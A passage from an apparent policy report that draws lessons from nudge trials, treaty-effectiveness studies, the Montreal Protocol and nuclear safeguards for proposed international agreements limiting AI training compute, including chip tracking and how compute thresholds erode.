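Governments may also be disappointed because the published evidence was too optimistic. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, which are small changes, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that don't alter people's options or costs. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in 26 trials from academic journals, and by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two units that design and test nudges for American governments.

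Much of the gap comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave dull ones unpublished. Small trials make this bias worse. The typical journal trial had 484 people in each group that got a nudge, so an effect had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 2 points and twenty teams run small trials of it. A few teams will get 5 or 6 points by luck and publish, while most of the others will find nothing significant and not publish. Someone who reads only the published papers will think the nudge is at least twice as effective as it is. The government units typically had about 10,000 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of less than 1 point, and they recorded every trial whatever the result.

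DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with a significant result was ten times as likely to be published as one without. Without this bias, the average in the journals would have been about 3.9 points. Publication bias therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 7.3 points between the two averages, or about two thirds.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in delivery and subject. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choices they faced, whereas the government units mostly sent letters and emails. The units were not repeating the academics' experiments, so the gap does not measure how much less effective a given nudge becomes when a government adopts it. Even the smaller effect can be worth having, because rewording a letter costs almost nothing.

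Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, think that publication bias is only part of the explanation. In an overlapping set of 123 trials, they found larger effects when researchers measured the result narrowly. For example, a text-message reminder about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccinations at the hospital group that sent it by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. When the count included patients' vaccinations anywhere in California, the increase was 1.0 point, and after eight weeks it was close to zero. Most of the extra patients would have been vaccinated somewhere else or a little later without the reminder.

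### Form without function

Lant Pritchett, who criticised randomized trials for neglecting economic growth, has also tried to explain why governments so often fail to carry out their own policies. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) ask why decades of reform efforts by donors and poor countries have added so little to governments' ability to do their work. They describe two habits that keep the failure going.

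The first is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without doing what the successful one does. The idea comes from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A government might set up an anti-corruption commission with a modern statute, a website and a respected chairman, but no investigators. Donors can easily check that the commission exists, and they often release money when it does. The donor can then report progress, while corrupt officials remain safe from investigation.

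Premature load bearing means giving an organisation a task before it is strong enough to do it. An early failure can leave the organisation weaker than before. For example, a new anti-corruption commission might learn how to build a case if it starts with small procurement frauds. If its first job is to prosecute the finance minister, it will probably lose, and people will stop bringing it evidence.

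Both ideas fit the Kenyan reform. The national programme kept the fixed-term contract but dropped the training that helped parents supervise the teacher, and the union soon removed the threat of dismissal. The ministry also hired 18,000 teachers while it was paying the few dozen in the trial three months late. In Bangladesh, each branch of the lender had to serve more than ten times as many households as in the pilots.

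Mimicry is easier to recognise afterwards than in advance, though, because most good institutions also copied something, and every new agency has laws and offices before it has results. To tell a young agency from one that only imitates a working agency, an observer needs to know whether it is getting better at its job, not how many laws and offices it has.

### Starting from a local problem

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017), in *Building State Capability*, recommend an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials begin with a problem that people in the country care about, such as medicines that never reach clinics, rather than with a model institution from abroad. They break the problem into causes, choose one they have the power and skill to tackle, and try something within weeks. Then they check what happened and adjust. The method resembles Lindblom's small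 steps but puts more weight on building an organisation's skill through practice.

A long effort to improve reading in India is a good example, although nobody began it as a test of this method. Bold and colleagues describe the Indian work as a natural next step after their own trial. Many Indian children reach the later years of primary school unable to read a simple paragraph, while their teachers continue with the syllabus. Pratham, an Indian education charity, groups children for part of the day by what they can read instead of by age. This worked well when Pratham's volunteers did the teaching, but training government teachers in Bihar and Uttarakhand to do it during the school year did not raise scores on its own.

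The teachers had understood the method, but they regarded finishing the syllabus as their real job. In Haryana, the state government therefore reserved an hour of the school day for the reading groups. It also had local supervisors practise the method before they coached teachers. In a randomized trial of this version by Banerjee, Duflo and others, pupils' Hindi scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations.

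The Indian case shows that a government system can learn to do something it had failed to do before. But the learning took years, and the organisers had a skilled charity and a team of economists to tell them which versions had failed. Most public agencies have neither. The evidence for the method in general is mainly case studies of successes, many of them written by its advocates. The theory is also hard to refute, because an advocate can always say that a failed reform needed one more round. A randomized trial across a large group of agencies would be more convincing.

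Officials must also act on what they learn, which they may not do even in rich countries. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 nudge trials. The cities went on to use the nudge in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference to whether they did. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) quotes the study's finding that cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had appeared to make things worse.

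The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter or email the city already sent. Staff could keep the new wording, but if the trial had created a new mailing, someone had to organise it every year. Agencies that want to learn from experiments should therefore build them into work they already do. An AI regulator could test two versions of an incident-reporting form that companies already have to fill in, and keep whichever produced fuller reports.

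### A capacity checklist

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any regulator or treaty body, including the AI regulators and UN bodies that governments are now setting up.

| Requirement | Question to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | Does it have enough skilled people, and do their managers reward the result it wants or only the number of visits and forms? |
| Money | Does its funding arrive on time, and could a government or company that dislikes its findings cut it off? |
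| Information | Can it learn what is happening without relying on the word of those it supervises? |
| Legal authority | Can it enter sites, demand records and impose penalties? |
| Political protection | Who will defend it when a powerful government, company or union objects? |
| A way to detect failure | What would its leaders see if it were not working, and would anyone outside see it too? |

Nobody has tested whether this list predicts success, and a body might manage despite being weak on one item. But strength in one area often does not make up for weakness in another. Kenyan schools had the legal authority to replace an ineffective contract teacher, but the government could not protect that authority from the union. No Lean Season had money, staff and a clear mandate, but its managers would have believed it was succeeding if they had not had a comparison group.

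Asking for examples guards against mimicry better than asking for documents. If a treaty gives inspectors the right to enter any data centre at a day's notice, for instance, a sceptical government should ask when they last did so, whether the host tried to stop them, and what they found. The inspection body could also arrange a hidden violation, with the host's agreement, and see whether its inspectors find it.

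A new treaty body has no such examples. The argument about premature load bearing suggests that it should start with a task it can manage, such as keeping a register of large data centres, before it tries to verify what each one is doing. That takes time, and anyone who expects extremely dangerous AI within a year or two will think it too slow. But states that restrain themselves because they trust the inspectors are worse off if the inspectors cannot do the job. They hold back while a rival carries on in secret, and they may stop watching that rival for themselves.

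## Statistical studies and histories of treaties

Even capable inspectors can do little for a treaty if states refuse to join it or join without changing their behaviour. Aid programmes offer little evidence on how often this happens, but governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects. Some researchers have pooled statistical evidence on what treaties achieve, and others have followed single agreements over decades.

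### What the pooled studies found

Steven Hoffman, who works on global health and law in Canada, led the largest attempt to pool the evidence. He wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team spent ten years on it, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to be combined, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. The team published the results in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*.

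Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to more child labour and no improvement in health, but linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to less child labour.

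Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues needed a common scale to combine studies of child labour, pollution and war. In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016), they planned to divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which would have shown roughly how large the effects were. The finished study used Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another finds that a different treaty cut it by 5%, with a standard error of 2. The first study gets a Z of 2 and the second a Z of 2.5, although the second treaty's percentage cut was only a quarter as large.

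This may make trade treaties look more effective than other treaties even if they are not. A trade study can use data on every pair of countries, which for 150 countries means 11,175 pairs, while a human rights study has data on only the 150 countries. The pairs are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller than those numbers suggest, but the same true effect would still tend to produce a higher Z in a trade study. The synthesis is therefore better evidence that trade treaties have an effect than that their effect is larger than that of other treaties.

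The team also compared how governments had designed the treaties. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, had better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators at large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations may do more to change how governments behave than the legal obligations that follow.

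### Who joins, and which treaties anyone has measured

Hoffman and colleagues had expected to find no randomized trials of treaties. Almost every result depends on comparing states that chose to join a treaty with states that did not, or with the same states before they joined.

That choice can bias the results in either direction. States often join treaties that require what they already planned to do, and the treaty then gets credit for what they would have done anyway. But states also sign treaties in response to serious problems, much as donors give aid to countries in trouble. Suppose countries with collapsing fish stocks sign a conservation agreement, and their stocks then fall by 5% a year instead of 8%, while stocks elsewhere hold steady. A simple comparison between the two groups would suggest that the agreement did harm.

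Political scientists had already argued about this in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule were more likely to follow it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these were mostly governments ready to follow it anyway, so the treaty had screened them rather than constrained them. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins answered that a treaty can do both. They questioned the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's correction for selection and attributed little of the gap between the two estimates to selection bias. Selection therefore does not automatically cancel a treaty's apparent effect, but researchers can get quite different answers depending on how they correct for it.

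The finding about signatures is open to a similar doubt. A government that has just decided to change its policy may sign a treaty to advertise the change, so the improvement would begin around the signing even if nobody had been persuaded during the negotiations. The bad results for the children's convention also may not mean that it harmed children. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Monitors may also find more abuse once they have a treaty as a reason to look for it.

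The larger problem in applying the synthesis to AI is its selection of treaties. It covers 53 treaties across six fields, fewer than nine per field on average. It includes only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Some important treaties also have almost no non-members to compare with members. Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of having nuclear weapons.

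A few treaties can also work well even when the average effect is small. If 45 treaties achieve nothing and five cut the harm they address by 40%, the average cut is 4%, which a study could easily miss. The synthesis gives good reason to doubt that a typical treaty on a new subject will work, but it is much weaker evidence about a treaty with unusually strong inspections and penalties, because states have signed so few of those.

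### High compliance with easy treaties

In the early 1990s many scholars of international law were more optimistic about treaties. They had found that states mostly comply, although violators are rarely punished. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, among others, concluded that most violations come from vague texts, weak administrations or sudden economic change, and that the remedy is discussion, technical help and openness.

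Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in one that has not. The two orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals do not matter. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and few would spend years negotiating one they expected everyone to break.

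They argued for measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They gave the example of two states that each charge 100% tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the states need a heavier threat to deter cheating. A 5% cut holds if a violation suspends the deal for two periods. The deepest cut that any threat can support is about 37%, and it requires the threat of suspending the deal forever. Even that may be optimistic, since Barrett's work suggests that the two states would renegotiate rather than leave the deal suspended.

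The first nuclear arms agreements between the superpowers fit this account. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. Its successor, SALT II, cut launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. A state could comply fully with either agreement and still expand its arsenal. In trade, however, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers. The country that lost a dispute under GATT could block retaliation, but under GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it.

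The hardest case for Downs and colleagues' theory is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It had no formal penalties, yet the two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. Downs and colleagues answer that this and later agreements look deep partly because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation is doubtful, since the Soviet Union lasted another four years. A better answer, which their theory allows, is that each side could punish cheating by building missiles again.

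Their account of oil tankers helps explain why transparency rules did so poorly in Hoffman's synthesis. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but inspectors could rarely catch a ship in the act, and typical discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil. Anyone can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port can detain one that lacks them, which costs the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Transparency and penalties probably each do little without the other, so a study that scores them separately could easily make transparency look useless.

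The synthesis may overstate the effect of enforcement. If states add penalties mainly to treaties that require a lot, those treaties will show larger effects partly because they required more. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

### The ozone agreement

Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about 1999. Downs and colleagues cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that polluters were willing to make these cuts anyway, and note that most of the cuts came before governments had ratified the protocol.

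The timing has another possible explanation. Du Pont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, six months after governments signed the protocol and nine months before it took effect. The company may have acted because it expected regulation, in which case the treaty worked before it was binding. But a major scientific report had appeared the same month, so the science alone may have persuaded Du Pont.

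Governments soon went much further than the first cuts, however much the treaty had contributed to those. The table shows the main steps for rich countries. Poorer countries had about ten years longer to meet the CFC limits.

| Year | What governments agreed |
| --- | --- |
| 1987 | Halve CFCs by about 1999 and freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | End CFCs by 2000, add two widely used solvents, and set up a fund for poorer countries |
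| 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, and add a pesticide and the first generation of CFC substitutes |
| 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol through two procedures. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) singles them out as a way to strengthen a treaty step by step. Governments add a new chemical by amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by adjustment, which binds every member without a new ratification. A two-thirds majority can pass an adjustment, though in practice members have decided by consensus. A parliament that ratified the protocol in 1988 therefore also agreed to any limits later set by adjustment.

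Panels of scientists and engineers, many of them from industry, report to the members at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of a chemical now have a substitute. These reports gave governments a reason to tighten a limit and some confidence that firms could meet it. Where no substitute was ready, as with asthma inhalers, governments allowed exemptions.

Trade restrictions and money persuaded reluctant countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Members stopped buying the listed chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so staying out cut a country off from more of this trade as membership grew. China and India refused to sign in 1987 but joined soon after the 1990 meeting promised to pay poorer countries' extra costs. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and global use of the listed ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by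 about 99%.

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and this self-reporting has failed at least once. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although governments reported production close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Researchers were able to detect the violation because CFCs leave traces in air that anyone can sample.

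### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it for military purposes. Its first rules for these checks, called safeguards, came in 1961. They covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and only when a state had agreed to inspection, usually as a condition of buying equipment. During the 1960s the agency extended the rules to large reactors and then to plants that process nuclear fuel.

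The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a much larger step. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in return they kept access to civilian technology. Inspectors compare the material they measure with the amount a plant should have according to its records. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60, it should have 90. If inspectors measure only 88, the 2-kilogram difference may be due to measurement error or theft.

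The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Measuring plutonium to check that none is missing works well at a small plant, but at one that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, an uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

The worse weakness was that inspectors looked mainly at what governments had declared. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it had been at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not entered on their earlier visits.

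Governments then expanded the system again. In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, a power it already had on paper. Inspectors also began to collect dust from surfaces, because a few particles of uranium can show whether anyone has enriched it nearby. The Additional Protocol of 1997 required states to report much more, including their production of enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit more places, often at a day's notice.

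But each state decides whether to accept the Additional Protocol. About 140 have, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the states causing most concern can refuse. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2016 and stopped in 2021. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could not punish it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency can only report violations to the Security Council, where five governments hold a veto.

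It is hard to say how much the whole system has achieved. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. But his fear is a poor guide to what would have happened without the system. American promises to defend allies, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest also kept the number down.

### When governments can tighten a binding agreement

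Both agreements were binding from the start and grew in steps as evidence came in. Governments could build an AI treaty the same way. It could begin with a register of large data centres and include a rule that lets a qualified majority later limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can vote for a faster timetable, and an outvoted government has to follow it or leave the treaty, whereas the nuclear system lets a government decline the stronger inspections and stay in good standing. The ozone rule is more useful when one holdout can ruin the result. But states are more reluctant to accept it because they must trust future majorities, and nuclear powers would probably be slower to trust them on AI than they were on refrigerants.

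Most treaties that start small do not grow this way. Downs and colleagues describe a plan for the Mediterranean that won agreement by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, after which pollution increased. The UN climate convention of 1992 was a framework convention like the one on ozone, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. In Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, Rakhyun Kim and Peter Bridgewater say that such treaties now produce many meetings and decisions but little change. Researchers more often assume that flexible rules help than measure whether they do. In Adipudi and Kim's (2024) model of 378 environmental agreements, from *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, treaties that can be amended score higher because the formula gives them extra points.

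Ozone agreements had advantages that climate agreements lacked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies, and financial help for poorer countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) adds a clearly defined scope. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and several of them expected to sell the replacements. Every tonne kept out of the air also did some good, so the first weak limits would have been worth having even if no further limits had followed. A few companies dominate AI development too, but AI has no ready substitute that offers the same profits and military uses without the danger. Hatz reviews critics who point out that governments do not agree about the risks of AI as they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

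Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium dust, but a model's abilities leave no such physical trace, and any proposal for an AI inspectorate has to deal with this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* therefore concentrates on development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, where checking looks more feasible. Like the ballast tanks, chips are easier to see than the behaviour that worries people, but checking them is useful only as long as dangerous training needs a lot of them.

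The nuclear system also had time to improve. The discovery in Iraq came 34 years after the IAEA opened, and governments took another six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. They learned of the gap because Iraq had lost a war over something else, and before Iraq had built a bomb. An AI treaty that improves only after someone exposes a violation would need similar luck much sooner.

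## What the proposed AI agreements would require

AI treaty proposals mostly focus on chips, which are easier to inspect than a model's abilities. They usually set a training compute threshold, a legal limit or trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model.

### A ban and the rules that support it

The most detailed design for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. Members would ban training runs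 above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose to limit the computation used in training, to slightly less than strong models of mid-2025 required. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

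To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips common in AI work) would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, and when authorities would finish registering the clusters.

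| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | All registered by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The treaty text sets a more optimistic deadline than this timetable, giving states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. The smallest clusters matter because a cheat could combine them. One 16-chip cluster would need two years for a forbidden training run, but 100 of them sharing the work could finish in about a week, using chips worth about $50 million. This estimate optimistically assumes that working over the internet causes no loss of efficiency. But Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have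 already trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable parameters over the internet, using chips on different continents.

Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid networks of small clusters and ban research that makes them more practical. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose models cheaper to train. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a cluster of 16 chips could complete in nine days a training run that would have taken it two years at the start.

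Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not check.

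Members would refuse to sell chips to states outside the coalition. If any state seemed to be building superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because partial restraint would not last. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

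These rules strengthen one another, but most would still do some good without the rest. A training limit without research controls would slow developers for some years, and a chip register without a training limit would let governments see who was building what. Leaving out one rule would mainly shorten the time for which the others work, and whether that shorter time would be useful depends on how much progress safety researchers could make in it. The rules therefore depend on each other less than factories do in the theory of the big push, where a factory built alone loses money.

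A more basic flaw is that the United States and China could each block surprise inspections of suspected sites on their own territory. They would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement, and both would have to approve such inspections. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by leaving each country free to use its own spies and to act alone against a violator. Between the two countries, the agreement would therefore depend on mutual threats, much as the 1987 missile treaty did.

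Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and sketch six stages that might lead to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. They would then exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would not take effect until the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the world would work out how to make superintelligence safe and then put the answers into practice.

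So the plan is only partly a big push. Its first three stages would count as incremental experimental governance if governments evaluated each one before going on. But Scher and colleagues offer no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, and they call the route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The route also conflicts with their warning that delay makes the job harder. Delay gives chips time to spread, and once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

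### Four institutions built in steps

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that companies keep building more powerful models, but under supervision. National regulators would require companies to notify them of the largest training runs, later to assess the risks, and eventually perhaps to get permission, as for rocket launches. An International AI Agency would write common standards, inspect data centres and help poorer countries share the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries whose rules the agency had not certified could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train the most powerful models together in a public-private project, starting with a pilot.

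Belfield's proposal relies more on rewards than on threats, since countries and companies that accept oversight get chips. Suppliers have a lot of power over buyers because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. As with the ozone agreement's trade restrictions, staying out would hurt a country more as more suppliers joined. But the reward would lose its value for a country that learned to make good chips itself, as China is trying to do. An American-led project would also give China a reason to stay out, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's final phase.

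National regulation would be useful without the other three institutions, and the agency could grow out of cooperation between the government institutes that already test AI models. The chips agreement would need the agency first, because otherwise nobody could certify a country's rules. Early steps may not last, though. Belfield counted on an American executive order that made developers report large training runs, and the US government revoked it four months after the paper's date.

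Belfield also says the whole plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres.

### How a computing threshold wears out

Better algorithms have already reduced the need for computing power. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

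Belfield treated 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it over time, since a run of 2 × 10^29 might be possible by 2030. Since June 2026 Anthropic has instead recommended a lower threshold of 10^25, which the European Union's AI Act already uses. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the recommendation is not an obvious attempt to gain an advantage.

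A ban at 10^24 operations would catch all these models today, but that limit is only a factor of 100 below 10^26. Developers would close that gap in a little over four years if the operations needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, or in two years if they fell to a tenth. After that, somebody could train the equivalent of a leading 2026 model without breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. But a lower limit would require tracking smaller clusters, and those below about 100 chips are hard to find.

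A low cap may erode more slowly than these calculations suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Figures from the largest runs would then overstate how quickly a low cap erodes.

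Developers can also get around a threshold without any new discovery. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the threshold. Scher and colleagues' ban would stop developers from training new teachers, but by mid-2025 they had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. Inspectors would not see someone using one of them as a teacher in a training run below 10^22 FLOP.

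The biggest change since Scher and colleagues wrote is in what existing models can do. They thought that running the models of August 2025 could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. McCandlish says that AI is now doing more of the research into algorithms. If so, a research ban has to cover AI systems as well as people, and inspectors need to know what a model is working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check.

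One alternative is to limit a measure of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would promise not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This deals with part of the erosion, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same. However, Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Inspectors would also need access to the model, which they don't need for counting chips.

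### What inspectors could check today

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from usable now to speculative. The table groups the main ones by what an inspector would have to do.

| Job | Usable now or fairly soon | Still needs research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find large data centres | Site visits, electricity use, trade records | Error rates for telling AI training from other heavy computing by electricity use |
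| Track chips | A register, and location checks that time a chip's replies to known servers | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Tell training from other work | Software that was 95% accurate with cooperative cloud companies | Software that works when the operator disguises the job |
| Count the operations in a run | Companies' own reports | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model |
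| Stop a forbidden run | Closing a cloud customer's account, export controls | Off-switches inside chips, and chips that need several governments' permission |

The tools a treaty between rivals would need most are mainly in the right-hand column. Ansari estimates that developing on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. Work begun in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari guesses that governments will lose control of chip production between 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train AI on scattered chips. These are one researcher's readings of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

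Scher and colleagues' plan is more feasible than these dates suggest, because it could start before the new chips are ready. They would put inspectors in data centres, limit the cables between chips so that the chips could run models but not train them, and turn off any chips whose use remained in doubt. They also think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years once governments had located them. These methods would be more expensive and intrusive than a meter, and the cable limits would become less reliable as developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

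The new hardware would not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter its meter, but Ansari thinks it implausible that anyone could do this to thousands of chips one by one. Inspectors could find the damage by taking apart a random sample. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory would be a greater danger, because every chip from that production run would have it.

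### How an agreement would end

Governments are more likely to accept strict limits if they know when the limits will end. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose has no end date. They suggest lifting restrictions when, for instance, safety researchers have a record of success over many years and agree that their methods work. But relaxing the rules would need the council's consent, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely.

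Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None of them names an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke therefore compared conditions that could trigger a higher computing limit. "Accuracy" in the table means how well a condition shows that the danger has fallen, and Finke gives it the most weight.

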